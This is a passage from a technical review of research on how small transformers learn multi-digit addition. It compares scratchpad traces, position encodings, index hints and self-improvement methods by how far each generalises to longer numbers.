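For sums of two numbers, Kasliwal also used a place-value trace with totals. For 482+357, the trace is 400+300+80+50+2+7 = 700+130+9 = 839. The small models reached 100% on addition after 100,000 training steps, but that test had only 25 sums, so their true accuracy could be as low as about 87%. On a larger test, a model trained for 50,000 steps correctly answered 510 of 514 sums of up to three digits and none of 486 four-digit sums.

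All these models first trained on Wikipedia text. In the preprint, Kasliwal calls such pretraining "an essential prerequisite" for learning arithmetic. The evidence is a comparison of models that trained on text for between 10 and 50,000 steps and then on arithmetic for 5,000 steps.

| Steps of training on text | Older design (GPT-2) | Newer design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 32% |
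| 20,000 | 5% | 33% |
| 50,000 | Not tested | 19% |

Each percentage is the share of problems solved out of 100, with 25 problems for each of the four operations. According to Kasliwal, models with almost no training on text did not learn to write the markers that open and close a trace.

This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' results. Their NanoGPT started from random weights, saw no ordinary text in the main comparison, and still reached 100% with three of the four formats. Kasliwal mistakenly says their success depended on pretraining. The two networks have the same number of layers and about 10.6 million weights each, excluding the weights that represent the vocabulary, so their size can't explain the conflict.

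One difference is the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues' models had a separate token for each character, a few dozen at most, while Kasliwal used GPT-2's tokeniser, whose 50,257 tokens raised the total number of weights to 49.3 million. Most of these tokens never occur in arithmetic, and the model has to learn not to write them. The tokeniser also turns many two- and three-digit numbers into single tokens, so the model must learn separately that the token for 482 stands for 400, 80 and 2. Training on text gives the model a chance to learn which tokens are common and how they are used.

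The amount of arithmetic training differs even more. Kasliwal used four passages of 256 tokens per step for 5,000 steps, or about five million tokens. That would fit roughly 110,000 short addition problems, but the training was split among four operations. Lee and colleagues trained their scratchpad models for 50,000 steps on addition alone, and Zhao and colleagues used 512 sums per step.

Kasliwal's models were sensitive to the amount of useful text in each passage. When a passage contained one problem and the rest was blank, 83% of the tokens were padding, which gave the model nothing to learn from, and accuracy across the four operations fell from 40% to 1%. Packing several problems into each passage solved this. Padding does no harm in itself. Zhao and colleagues also padded their examples, but theirs almost filled the available space. Kasliwal's padded models had too little to learn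 from, and the same may be true of the models with no pretraining.

The results for the older design support the same conclusion. It is more similar to NanoGPT than the newer design is, yet it solved only 5% of the problems even after 20,000 steps of pretraining on text. Lee and colleagues' model did far better without pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the difference between the two models. The newer design reached 100% on addition only after Kasliwal extended its arithmetic training from 5,000 to 100,000 steps. Kasliwal did not do the same for a model without pretraining, which would have been the most direct test of whether pretraining is necessary.

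The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that some exposure to text helps a model learn the form of a trace when it has a large vocabulary and little arithmetic training. Too much exposure may hinder this, though the drop from 33% to 19% comes from a single run of each configuration. A small vocabulary and longer training can replace pretraining, at least for addition.

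## Traces tested on longer numbers

More detailed steps cut the number of examples a model needs, but they do not by themselves let it add longer numbers. Lee and colleagues trained a NanoGPT on sums of up to three digits with the detailed scratchpad and then gave it 8465+3541, which is 12006. The model wrote the two numbers as [8,4,6] and [3,5,1], and gave the length of each as three digits. It then added the three columns correctly and answered 1197, which is 846+351.

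### The dropped digit

To locate the error, Lee and colleagues supplied more and more of the correct trace and let the model continue from there. The model could still apply the column rule, but it went wrong earlier, when it copied the digits of the question into the trace.

| Correct text supplied | What the model wrote next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Copied the numbers as 846 and 351 | 1197 |
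| Both numbers, split into digits, and their lengths | Began the columns with 846 and 354 | 1200 |
| The same, and the units column | Skipped the tens column, then added the hundreds and the thousands | 1196 |
| The same, and the tens and hundreds columns | Added the thousands correctly, but wrote the partial answer 2,0,0,6 as 2,0,6 | 1006 |
| Every line except the final answer | Copied the partial answer with a zero missing | 1206 |

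In the last case, the model only had to copy 2,0,0,6 and put the final carry in front, but it lost a digit.

A solved four-digit example in the prompt did not help either. Given the complete correct trace for 8465+3541, the model copied 1946+3598 as 194 and 358 and correctly added those to get 552. When the prompt also contained every step for 1946+3598, the model answered 554 instead of 5544.

In training, an answer had four digits only if the last carry was 1, and otherwise it had at most three. All seven printed answers follow this rule, with four digits after a carry of 1 and three after a carry of 0. The model seems to have learned how long a trace and its answer should be, along with the steps. Lee and colleagues give examples of the failure but no accuracy rate, so it is unclear how often each kind of slip occurs.

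A model can fail on sums shorter than ones it can already do, so difficulty does not explain its failures on longer sums. Lee and colleagues removed all sums with two-digit numbers from the training set and trained a reverse-format model on the remaining 7,655, which had only one- and three-digit numbers. The model could add one- and three-digit numbers but not two-digit ones. With absolute position encoding, the digits of a two-digit sum fall at positions where the training examples had something else. Kasliwal's place-value trace failed in the same way, with no correct answers on four-digit sums.

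### Rewriting the digits that remain

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues found the same error in a model more than ten times as large (*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and was pretrained on ordinary text, on 120,000 sums of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. They then compared three traces on longer sums, using 100 test sums at each length.

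| Trace | Text for 528+967 |
|---|---|
| Basic | 528+967: 0+8+7=15, 1+2+6=9, 0+5+9=14, 1495 |
| Random spaces | The same text, with a 30% chance of an extra space between any two characters |
| Recursive | 528+967: 0+8+7=15, =5, 25+69: 1+2+6=9, =95, 5+9: 0+5+9=14, =495, =1495 |

In every step, the first number is the carry. A model writing the basic trace has to go back to the question for each column and find the next digit of both numbers. The recursive trace rewrites the digits not yet added before each step, starting from the units, so the next digit of each number always comes first. After each step it also rewrites the answer so far. (By Shen and colleagues' definition the question itself has its digits reversed too, although their printed example, like the one above, leaves it in ordinary order.)

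| Trace | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Recursive | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

With only 100 sums per length, the 55% could be off by about ten points either way, but the differences between the traces are far larger.

In one printed error, the model trained on the basic trace wrote only ten column steps for the 11-digit sum 90894030287+67924160281. It skipped the tens digit of the first number and the hundreds digit of the second. Every column total was correct, and the answer was the exact sum of the remaining ten-digit numbers. NanoGPT had also dropped digits from different places in the two numbers.

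The model trained with random spaces did one column of a 12-digit sum correctly and then wrote only blanks. The model trained on the recursive trace got all thirteen columns of a 13-digit sum right but made a mistake when it copied the answer for the last time. It should have put a 9 in front of 606598380615, but it wrote 96598380615, which is two digits short, as if it had copied the first 6 and then continued from the second.

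Random spaces add no information to a trace, but they shift the digits' positions from one example to the next, so a model can no longer rely on finding the tens digit at a fixed place and has to locate it another way. This was enough for the model to add numbers one digit longer than those in training, and it worked about equally well whether the model started from random weights or from GPT-2's.

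Shen and colleagues report that the recursive trace, by contrast, helped the pretrained model add longer numbers but did not help a model trained from scratch. This may be because most of the recursive trace is copying, which a model can learn from ordinary text, where names and phrases recur. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the earlier failure of Lee and colleagues' detailed scratchpad, which also rewrites the remaining digits and the partial answer at every step and was used with a model that had no pretraining.

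Some of the recursive trace's advantage comes from reversing the digits of the two numbers, which helped it reach longer sums. The basic trace left the digits in ordinary order, so the two traces differ in digit order as well as in the amount of repetition.

### Hiding the earlier steps

At each step, a person adding by hand needs only the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far. A transformer writing the twelfth step can also use the previous eleven, and may learn to depend on them. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) designed a trace, called an inductive scratchpad, that prevents this.

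Let Q be the question and s[1], s[2] and so on the successive states of the calculation. An inductive scratchpad applies one function g again and again:

s[1] = g(Q), s[2] = g(Q, s[1]), s[3] = g(Q, s[2]), and so on.

To make an ordinary transformer work this way, a mask blocks it from using any state except the latest one, and the position numbering restarts with each state. The step from state 20 to state 21 then has the same form as the step from state 1 to state 2. Another option is to cut the training text into separate pairs of neighbouring states.

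Abbe and colleagues first showed the need for this on a different problem. The model received a list of links between 24 points and had to decide whether two of the points were connected, using a trace that followed the links one at a time. The path had 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The number of points and links stayed the same, so only the trace became longer. A model trained on an ordinary trace soon got every training problem right but failed on the longer paths, while a model trained on the inductive version handled them.

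Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of a step by the smallest number of earlier tokens that give useful information about the next one. For the ordinary trace this number was only three, so each step was easy. The model therefore learned the trace quickly, but it did not learn to continue for longer than it had in training.

For addition, they trained networks of about 10 million weights from scratch, with absolute position encoding and two input formats. In the shift method, random letters pad both numbers to a fixed width, and a dollar sign marks where each number begins. The example below is 46+98, padded to a small width.

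| State | First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | fs$46 | ih$98 | $kckn | 0 |
| After the units | 6fs$4 | 8ih$9 | 4$kck | 1 |
| After the tens | 46fs$ | 98ih$ | 44$kc | 1 |
| Final answer | | | 144$kc | |

At each step the model adds the last digit of each number and the carry. For 46 + 98, it first adds 6 + 8 = 14, writes 4 at the front of the answer and carries 1. It then moves the last character of each number to the front, which brings the tens digits to the end, and adds 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. After the next move both numbers end in a dollar sign, so no digits remain, and the model puts the last carry in front of 44 to get 144. The digits to add are at the same two positions in every state, so the model never has to search for them.

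Abbe and colleagues trained this version on numbers of up to 4 digits, padded to 30 places, and repeated the training from ten different random starting points (seeds). The median run could add numbers of up to 26 digits, and some runs reached 30, the most that the padding allows.

The other format, the random-space method, looks more like an ordinary sum. Each number has up to 30 places, with blanks scattered among its digits. For each column, the model writes where each digit appears in the question, then the digit itself, the carry and the answer so far. The question stays visible throughout. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the median run could add 18-digit numbers, and some runs could add 20-digit numbers.

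These results depend heavily on padding. In the shift method, a 26-digit sum takes up as many places as a 4-digit one, with more digits and fewer padding letters. The position numbers also restart at each state, so the model never reaches a position it did not see in training. A longer sum has more steps, but the model does not use more text at each step. Abbe and colleagues say they could not avoid such formatting with absolute position encoding. They expect that pretraining and relative position encoding, which marks distances between tokens, would reduce the need for it.

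The outcome also depended on the random seed and on the settings for dropout and weight decay, two techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. If these are too strong, the model becomes slightly less certain of each token, and over a long trace these small uncertainties add up to frequent errors.

Abbe and colleagues note that their shift method resembles the recursive trace of Shen and colleagues, and they attribute the shift method's success on much longer numbers to the enforced forgetting. That is plausible, since forgetting made the difference on the graph problem. But they did not test the shift method on addition without the mask, and the two studies also differ in padding, pretraining and training lengths.

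### Copying with a small edit

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a trace made mostly of copying. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that works on a long tape of symbols and changes one symbol at a time. A Turing Program writes out the whole tape after every step, so each version is nearly identical to the one before. Hou and colleagues reasoned that because some transformers can copy text longer than any in their training data, a calculation made almost entirely of copying might also extend to longer inputs.

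In the trace for 4324+139, letters mark the column that the model is adding, with a to j standing for the digits 0 to 9.

| Text | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The question |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | The letters e and j mark the units digits, 4 and 9. Their sum is 13, so the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | The units digits have gone, and c and d mark the tens digits, 2 and 3. With the carry, the sum is 6, which goes in front of the 3 |
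| 4d+b(0,463) | The hundreds digits are 3 and 1, which add up to 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | The first number has a thousands digit, 4. The symbol ^ shows that the second has run out of digits |
| 4463 | The answer |

To write the third line, for example, the model copies 43 from the line above and writes c for the 2 that follows. It leaves out the e, copies the plus sign and the 1, writes d for the 3 and leaves out the j. It then has only one sum to do, 2 + 3 + 1, and copies the old answer after the new digit. The model never has to count digits or look further back than the previous line.

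Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million weights from scratch on numbers of 2 to 50 digits, choosing the length of each number separately. They tested it on 288 sums at each length and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. At 100 digits, the model got 98% right. It also handled sums of two numbers with different lengths, up to 92 digits.

How well the trace worked on longer numbers also depended on how the model encoded token positions. Hou and colleagues tried the trace with several position encodings, and it extended well beyond 50 digits with one called Hard-ALiBi. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which picks out earlier tokens to draw on. Under Hard-ALiBi, six of the 16 heads can use only the most recent tokens (one head the last one, another the last two, and so on up to six). The other ten can use any earlier token but receive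 no information about its position. Neither group depends on how far a token is from the start of the text.

Such a model can copy by matching. The short-range heads identify the last few characters it has written, the long-range heads find the same characters in the previous line, and the model writes whatever came next there. Hou and colleagues prove that a transformer can in principle carry out Turing Programs this way, provided that no sequence of n characters (for some fixed n) occurs twice in the input or within a state of the tape. If a sequence does repeat, the model may continue from the wrong place. The recursive trace's error with the two 6s looks like this kind of mistake.

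Random sums rarely test that condition. Only about 2% of pairs of random 100-digit numbers contain a repeated run of six digits, so the 98% result is little evidence of how the model handles numbers such as 121212..., where nearly every run repeats.

In the tests, Hou and colleagues also gave the model only the latest 500 tokens it had written, the same length as the passages it was trained on. Counting each character as a token, a full trace takes about 4,000 tokens for two 50-digit numbers and about 16,000 for two 100-digit numbers. At 100 digits, 500 tokens cover little more than the last two lines of the trace. The cut-off therefore acts much like the mask in an inductive scratchpad, and the model's input is never longer than in training, however long the sum.

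Getting 98% of such traces right takes very reliable copying. If errors are independent, it means about one wrong token in 800,000.

Hou and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. Results on longer sums varied significantly between runs, although less than in the earlier addition study they use for comparison, so a single new run could do noticeably better or worse than 98% at 100 digits. They acknowledge that in some of their experiments accuracy falls on inputs only a little longer than those used in training, and that traces this long are not necessarily useful in practice.

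The same recipe also worked for multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number, where the model got about 97% right at 100 digits after training on up to 50. Models trained to predict single steps of ten randomly generated Turing machines were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. That test did not chain the steps together, so it does not show what happens when errors build up.

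### Scratchpad format and position encoding

Kazemnejad and colleagues had already found in 2023, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, that a scratchpad does not always help with longer inputs and that its format matters a great deal. They compared several position encodings on a set of reasoning tasks. On some tasks, a model with no position encoding did better on longer inputs than models with specialised encodings. Such a model can still work out the order of the tokens, because each token can draw only on those before it.

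The gain for addition was small. Hou and colleagues report that the best model trained on up to 8 digits managed 9 digits. It had no position encoding, and the digits were written in reverse order.

Hou and colleagues list this work among five studies in which training on scratchpads did not significantly improve length generalisation. Their own result suggests one reason is that a trace made up mostly of copying can extend to longer sums only if the model can copy longer strings, and many position encodings do not allow that.

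### What a finite test can establish

The accuracies above come from samples of sums at a few lengths, so they cannot rule out failures at untested lengths. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a model with a guarantee for every length: Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that accepts images and text, fine-tuned to do one column at a time. An ordinary program lays the sum out on a grid and shows the model an image of three cells holding the carry and the column's two digits. The model returns the answer digit, the new carry and the next operation. The program writes these on the grid and moves to the next column, and the model receives nothing else from earlier steps.

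Only 242 different pictures can occur in addition, because each of the two digit cells is either blank or holds one of ten digits, and the carry is 0 or 1 (11 × 11 × 2). If the model gets all 242 right and the program laying out the grid is correct, the model gets every sum of every length right. Mohsenvand proved this with a proof-checking program, then tested the model on the pictures, and it got them all right. Cai and colleagues had already used the same kind of argument for their recursive network.

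The checks have to work on real hardware, where rounding errors slightly change the model's outputs. Mohsenvand measured the correct output's lead over the next-best output for each picture. The smallest lead, for 5+6 without a carry, was nearly three times the largest shift seen when the model processed several pictures at once.

Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length for ordinary traces, in which each step can draw on all the earlier ones. The proof uses a model that looks up every step correctly but has one extra attention head, whose small error grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, some version of this model passes them all but fails on a longer run. If the same model has access to only the current step, it is correct at every length.

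An ordinary trace may still work on long sums, but passing tests can never prove that it will. The guarantee also relies on conventional code, rather than the model, to find the next digits and keep track of the column. NanoGPT failed at that part of the task, although its column sums were right.

Mohsenvand compared the one-column model with current models on 220 problems, which included sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The one-column model solved all 220, while length still affected the current models' results.

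| Model | Problems solved out of 220 |
|---|---|
| One-column model | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, answering directly | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, with written reasoning | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly failed by reaching the limit of 32,768 output tokens on long problems. A Turing Program would reach that limit at about 145 digits, so a model that added 1,000-digit numbers within the limit must have used much shorter working. The small Qwen model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, although the steps were its own, not a trace it had been trained to follow.

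### More text or better text

For two ten-digit numbers, the recursive trace takes about 300 characters, not counting spaces, and the basic trace takes about 120. The extra length is all repetition, because the model could have worked out everything in the trace from the question and the earlier steps. The repetition puts the next digits in a predictable place.

The random spaces also lengthen the text, and they raised accuracy at 11 digits from 0% to 99% without any repetition. The added length can't explain that gain, because the spaces work by shifting the digits around. None of these experiments compared the recursive trace with an equally long trace padded with meaningless text, which would have directly separated the effect of length from that of content.

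The information in the steps does not explain the differences between the studies' results either. Lee and colleagues' detailed scratchpad, the recursive trace, the shift method, the Turing Programs and the scratchpad that Nye and colleagues designed in 2021 all record the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far. Yet the models trained on these traces could add numbers anywhere from 0 to 50 digits beyond the training length. The studies differed more in how the model found its place in the text than in what the steps recorded.

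Extra text can also hurt performance. In the logic experiments of Tong and colleagues, models that wrote out a proof made fewer wrong judgements than models that answered directly, but they often failed to reach a verdict on the statements with the longest proofs. The model that filled its answer with blanks after one column of a 12-digit sum failed in a similar way.

In those experiments, written proofs helped more when there were more possible problems and less when the proofs had more steps. Longer numbers bring both more possible sums and more steps, so the result does not predict whether a trace will help with longer sums. The methods that worked on the longest additions limited how much text the model could see at once, with either a mask or a 500-token window.

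The studies differ in too many ways to rank their methods by the number of digits reached.

| Experiment | Model | Trained on | Result on longer sums | Position information | Changes to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, detailed scratchpad | 10.6 million weights, from scratch | Up to 3 digits | Failed at 4 | Absolute | None |
| Shen and colleagues, recursive trace | 124 million weights, pretrained | 2 to 10 digits | 96% at 12, 55% at 13 | Absolute | Digits reversed |
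| Abbe and colleagues, random-space method | About 10 million weights, from scratch | Up to 10 digits | 18 digits in the median run | Absolute, restarting at each state | Blanks among the digits |
| Abbe and colleagues, shift method | About 10 million weights, from scratch | Up to 4 digits | 26 digits in the median run | Absolute, restarting at each state | Padded with random letters |
| Hou and colleagues, Turing Program | 150 million weights, from scratch | 2 to 50 digits | 98% at 100 | Hard-ALiBi | None |

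The methods rank differently depending on whether the gain is measured in added digits or as a multiple of the trained length. The Turing Program added 50 digits and the shift method only 22, but the shift method multiplied the trained length by 6.5 and the Turing Program by 2. The shift method also had the most artificial input, while the Turing Program took its questions in ordinary form. Hou and colleagues note that a model with no written steps, using letters to mark the columns and a different position encoding, went from 40 digits to 100, a somewhat larger increase than the Turing Program's.

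## Lining up digits by position instead of writing steps

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a model on sums of up to 40 digits, and it could then add 100-digit numbers with no written steps. They divide addition into finding the two digits of the current column and adding them to the carry. The adding has only 200 cases, all of which appear in short sums. They regard finding the digits as the main obstacle to adding longer numbers, because it requires precise access to positions in the text, and those positions change with the length of the numbers.

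Their error counts support this. Models trained on up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong because they added digits next to the right ones. Errors on longer sums were about equally common with and without a carry, so carrying was not the main problem. With most position encodings, the models also failed to find where the sum began or ended, and stopped too early. NanoGPT made the same kind of mistake when it dropped a digit in its detailed scratchpad and then added the remaining columns correctly.

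If this diagnosis is right, the recursive and state-copying traces worked on long sums largely because they put the next digits where the model could find them. A method that only lines up the digits should then work without written steps.

### Letters that label the columns

The simplest such method puts a letter, called an index hint, in front of each digit to name its column. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced index hints. In the reverse format, 128+367 becomes a1b2c8+a3b6c7>c5b9a4, where > replaces the equals sign. Once the model has written c, it can find the two earlier c's, read the 8 and the 7 that follow them, and write 5. Transformers learn this search easily, and it works the same way however long the numbers are.

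Index hints add more detail than the reverse format but less than a simplified scratchpad. The model has to write the correct letter before every answer digit, which doubles the length of the answer, but it writes no column totals or carries.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain the benefit with a small programming language called RASP-L, in which a single transformer layer can carry out each line. RASP-L forbids arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the question, because position markers that allow this arithmetic at 20 digits may not allow it at 50. They conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Reversed addition with index hints has such a program, while ordinary addition needs the forbidden arithmetic on positions.

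Without hints, their models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. With hints, models could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the top digit first or last. Sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381+619=1000, were harder for the top-first models. Most of the 20 reverse-order runs got these sums right at 50 digits once the training sums went beyond 40 digits, while the top-first models failed. Top-first models also succeeded when the training data contained carry chains of every length in equal shares. So carries can still be an obstacle after the digits are lined up, but mainly for models that write the top digit first.

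Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined index hints with the reverse format and a relative position encoding called FIRE, which learns a function of the distance between two tokens. During training, they also drew the position numbers at random from a wide range, so that the model would already have seen the ones it needed for long sums. Their base model had 25 million weights. As they trained it on longer sums, the length it could handle grew faster than the training length.

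| Longest training sums | Longest sums the model could add |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

These are the best results from several runs. With training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten runs scored over 98% on 100-digit sums, but others with the same settings did far worse, although all ten were perfect on sums of the trained lengths. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data could cause such differences. A larger model did not help. One with 5 million weights scored 80% on 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million.

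In one test, they rewrote the question so that the two digits of each column stood side by side, which removes the need to match digits across two numbers. The models still failed on longer sums, and their errors moved to neighbouring digits of the answer. Lining up digits therefore also has to help a model find the right pair for each digit of the answer.

### One position number for each column

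The letters take up tokens, but position encodings can hold the same information without lengthening the text. Two groups found this independently in May 2024.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, give digits of equal place value the same position number. They pad the numbers with zeros to equal length, allow one extra digit in the answer, and write the answer starting with the units digit. The text for 128+367 is 128+367=5940, between a start marker and an end marker.

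| Token | start | 1 | 2 | 8 | + | 3 | 6 | 7 | = | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Coupled position | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In 128 + 367 = 495, the units digits 8, 7 and 5 all have position 8, the tens digits 2, 6 and 9 have position 7, and the hundreds digits 1, 3 and 4 have position 6. The first number could start at any position, and during training the program chooses the starting position at random for every sum, so that even short sums train the position markers that long sums will need. The highest position number the designer allows limits the length of the sums.

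To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the 1 and the 3 at position 6 and any carry from the tens column, which it can work out from the three digits at position 7. Cho and colleagues examined a trained one-layer model and found two attention heads that divided the work this way. One attended to the two digits of the current column, and the other to the two digits and the answer digit of the previous column. Units-first addition requires these same five digits for each answer digit, however long the numbers are.

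Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer network with two heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the number of values that represent each token. For d = 37, this is 1,022 digits. They construct the network by hand, so the proof does not guarantee that training will find it. They also show that a one-layer network with no position information cannot learn addition, because it cannot distinguish 128+367= from 182+367= and so must start both answers with the same digit. Its best possible accuracy is 6.2% for three-digit sums and 0.13% for five-digit sums.

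Cho and colleagues counted a length as solved if the median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. One-layer models trained on up to 10 digits solved sums of up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits raised this to 135, and training on up to 30 raised it to 200, the longest sums the setup allowed. In a separate experiment with a higher limit, a model trained on up to 160 digits did very well on 500-digit sums. Models with index hints, also trained on up to 30 digits, did not get beyond about 50 digits and failed completely from 70. Cho and colleagues had to write their own version of index hints because the original code was unavailable, but their result is close to the 45 digits that Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported for the same training length.

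Adding layers did not help here either. Models with one to five layers did about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse, perhaps because a more powerful network can find shortcuts that fit only the training lengths. Zero-padding and reversal helped the one-layer model a great deal, but larger models depended on them less.

The other scheme, Abacus embeddings, counts digits from the start of each number. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, write all three numbers units first, without padding. The sum 128+367 becomes 821+763=594, with positions 1 2 3 0 1 2 3 0 1 2 3. The reversal is necessary because otherwise the hundreds digit 1 and the tens digit 6 in 128+67 would both get position 1. In training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, and in testing it starts at 1.

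McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer models for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. The best design reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, averaged over three runs, and their models could add numbers of up to 120 digits. Roughly 120 is also the highest position number that training covers, because a count that starts at 100 reaches 120 on the last digit of a 21-digit answer.

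| Method | Trained on | Result on longer sums | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE (Zhou, Alon and colleagues) | 1 to 40 digits | Over 98% at 100 | Best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues) | 1 to 20 digits | Up to 99% at 100 | Mean of 3 |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 1 to 30 digits | Over 95% at 200 | Median of 8 |

The last column matters as much as the accuracy, because a median result shows that a method usually works, while a best-of-ten result shows only that it can. Position numbers are therefore more reliable than index hints, and they also work on longer numbers. They extended the trained length by more than the Turing Programs did, with far smaller networks and without a written trace. This is the strongest evidence that the obstacle in adding two long numbers is finding the matching digits.

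### Training on its own slightly longer answers

Position numbers require someone to know the structure of the task in advance. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tried to reach longer sums without this knowledge. They used an ordinary transformer with 14 million weights, no position encoding and no written intermediate steps. Such a model can often add numbers one digit longer than those it trained on, and they used this ability repeatedly to reach longer sums.

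For reversed addition, in which the question and the answer both start with the units, it ran as follows.

1. Train the model on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits.
2. Let it answer 50,000 sums that are one digit longer.
3. Train it further on the old sums and these new ones, with its own answers as the targets.
4. Repeat with sums one digit longer again.

Half of each round's training comes from the newest sums. The model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits without being given correct answers for any sum longer than 16 digits. This took about 84 rounds and 4.2 million sums that the model answered itself. Lee and colleagues (2023) needed fewer examples, 1,000 to 5,000 per extra digit, but theirs required correct answers from outside the model.

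Mistakes in the answers can become training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the accuracy of each new batch of answers with the accuracy of the resulting model on the next length, and in most cases the second was lower. This is why accuracy on ordinary addition, written with the most significant digit first and starting from 10 digits, collapsed after a few rounds.

A filter based on answer length stopped the collapse without checking whether answers were correct. Wrong answers are often too short, because the model drops digits. These dropped digits probably would not average out over many examples, because they are a consistent mistake, unlike random wrong digits. All the problems in a round add numbers of the same length, so correct answers differ in length by at most one digit. The filter discards any answer shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a threshold,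 which was two digits for addition. After 60 rounds with the filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits and could add numbers of up to about 75 digits.

A second filter compares the answers of several models and keeps only those on which most models agree. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues used it for multiplication, where the model did write out intermediate steps. For five-digit by six-digit products, single models got 31% right on average, while answers shared by at least four of five models were 93.3% correct. Without filters, even with written steps, the model got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit products right after seven rounds, and its mistakes often came from leaving out steps.

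The model that adds 70-digit numbers has trained on 70-digit sums, so this result differs from going from 30 digits to 200 in one jump. The model only has to extend reliably by one digit at a time. However, the method doesn't require changes to the network or the text of the sums.

### How models that answer directly still fail

Two studies from 2026 suggest that finding the digits to add is only the first difficulty for a model that writes the leading digit first. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums cover all 200 cases of the column rule, so a failure on three-digit sums cannot come from a missing case. Shintani then added training examples aimed at one error at a time and compared the effect with that of adding an equal amount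 of other data.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Exact answers before and after the targeted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The model can do 49+07 but not 049+007 | 0.08% to 44.3% |
| Carry | It treats the hundreds digit of the answer as a signal that there was a carry | 0–0.7% to 2.5–4.5% |
| Recombination | The top two digits are right but the lower two do not match them | 31–42% to 54–70% |
| Tens digit | Only the tens digit is wrong | 66.4% to 82.2% on the hardest sums |

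Each comparison has its own starting model, so the percentages do not form one series. The second stage occurs because the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 in the training sums and only records the carry. Training never required the model to learn that this digit could be the sum of two other digits.

Shintani also tried simplified versions of coupled and digit-based position numbers. None solved the layout problem, and the coupled version got no sums right in the three-digit layout. The only thing that helped was showing the model small sums in that layout. The conditions were much less favourable than those of Cho and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to contradict theirs. The training sums had a single length, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found that a model trained to count did not extend to longer sequences at all when every training sequence had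 the same length. The answers also began with the leading digit, and the coupled model had not fully learned even the two-digit sums, getting 79.9% of them right. The experiment shows that position numbers do not make up for training on a single length.

The other study concerns looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly before they answer. Looping lets a model do more computation on harder problems, one of the advantages Nye and colleagues expected from a scratchpad, without writing any extra text. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) adapted the number of repeats to the difficulty of the problem and trained on the final answers alone. They found that their method generalised to longer inputs better than the methods they compared it with.

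Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found the method unreliable. They trained 32 copies of the model on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, with no position encoding, and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Some copies stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others failed on sums only slightly longer than those in training. Varying the number of repeats during training made the results more consistent.

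| Repeats during training | Accuracy with the best number of repeats | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
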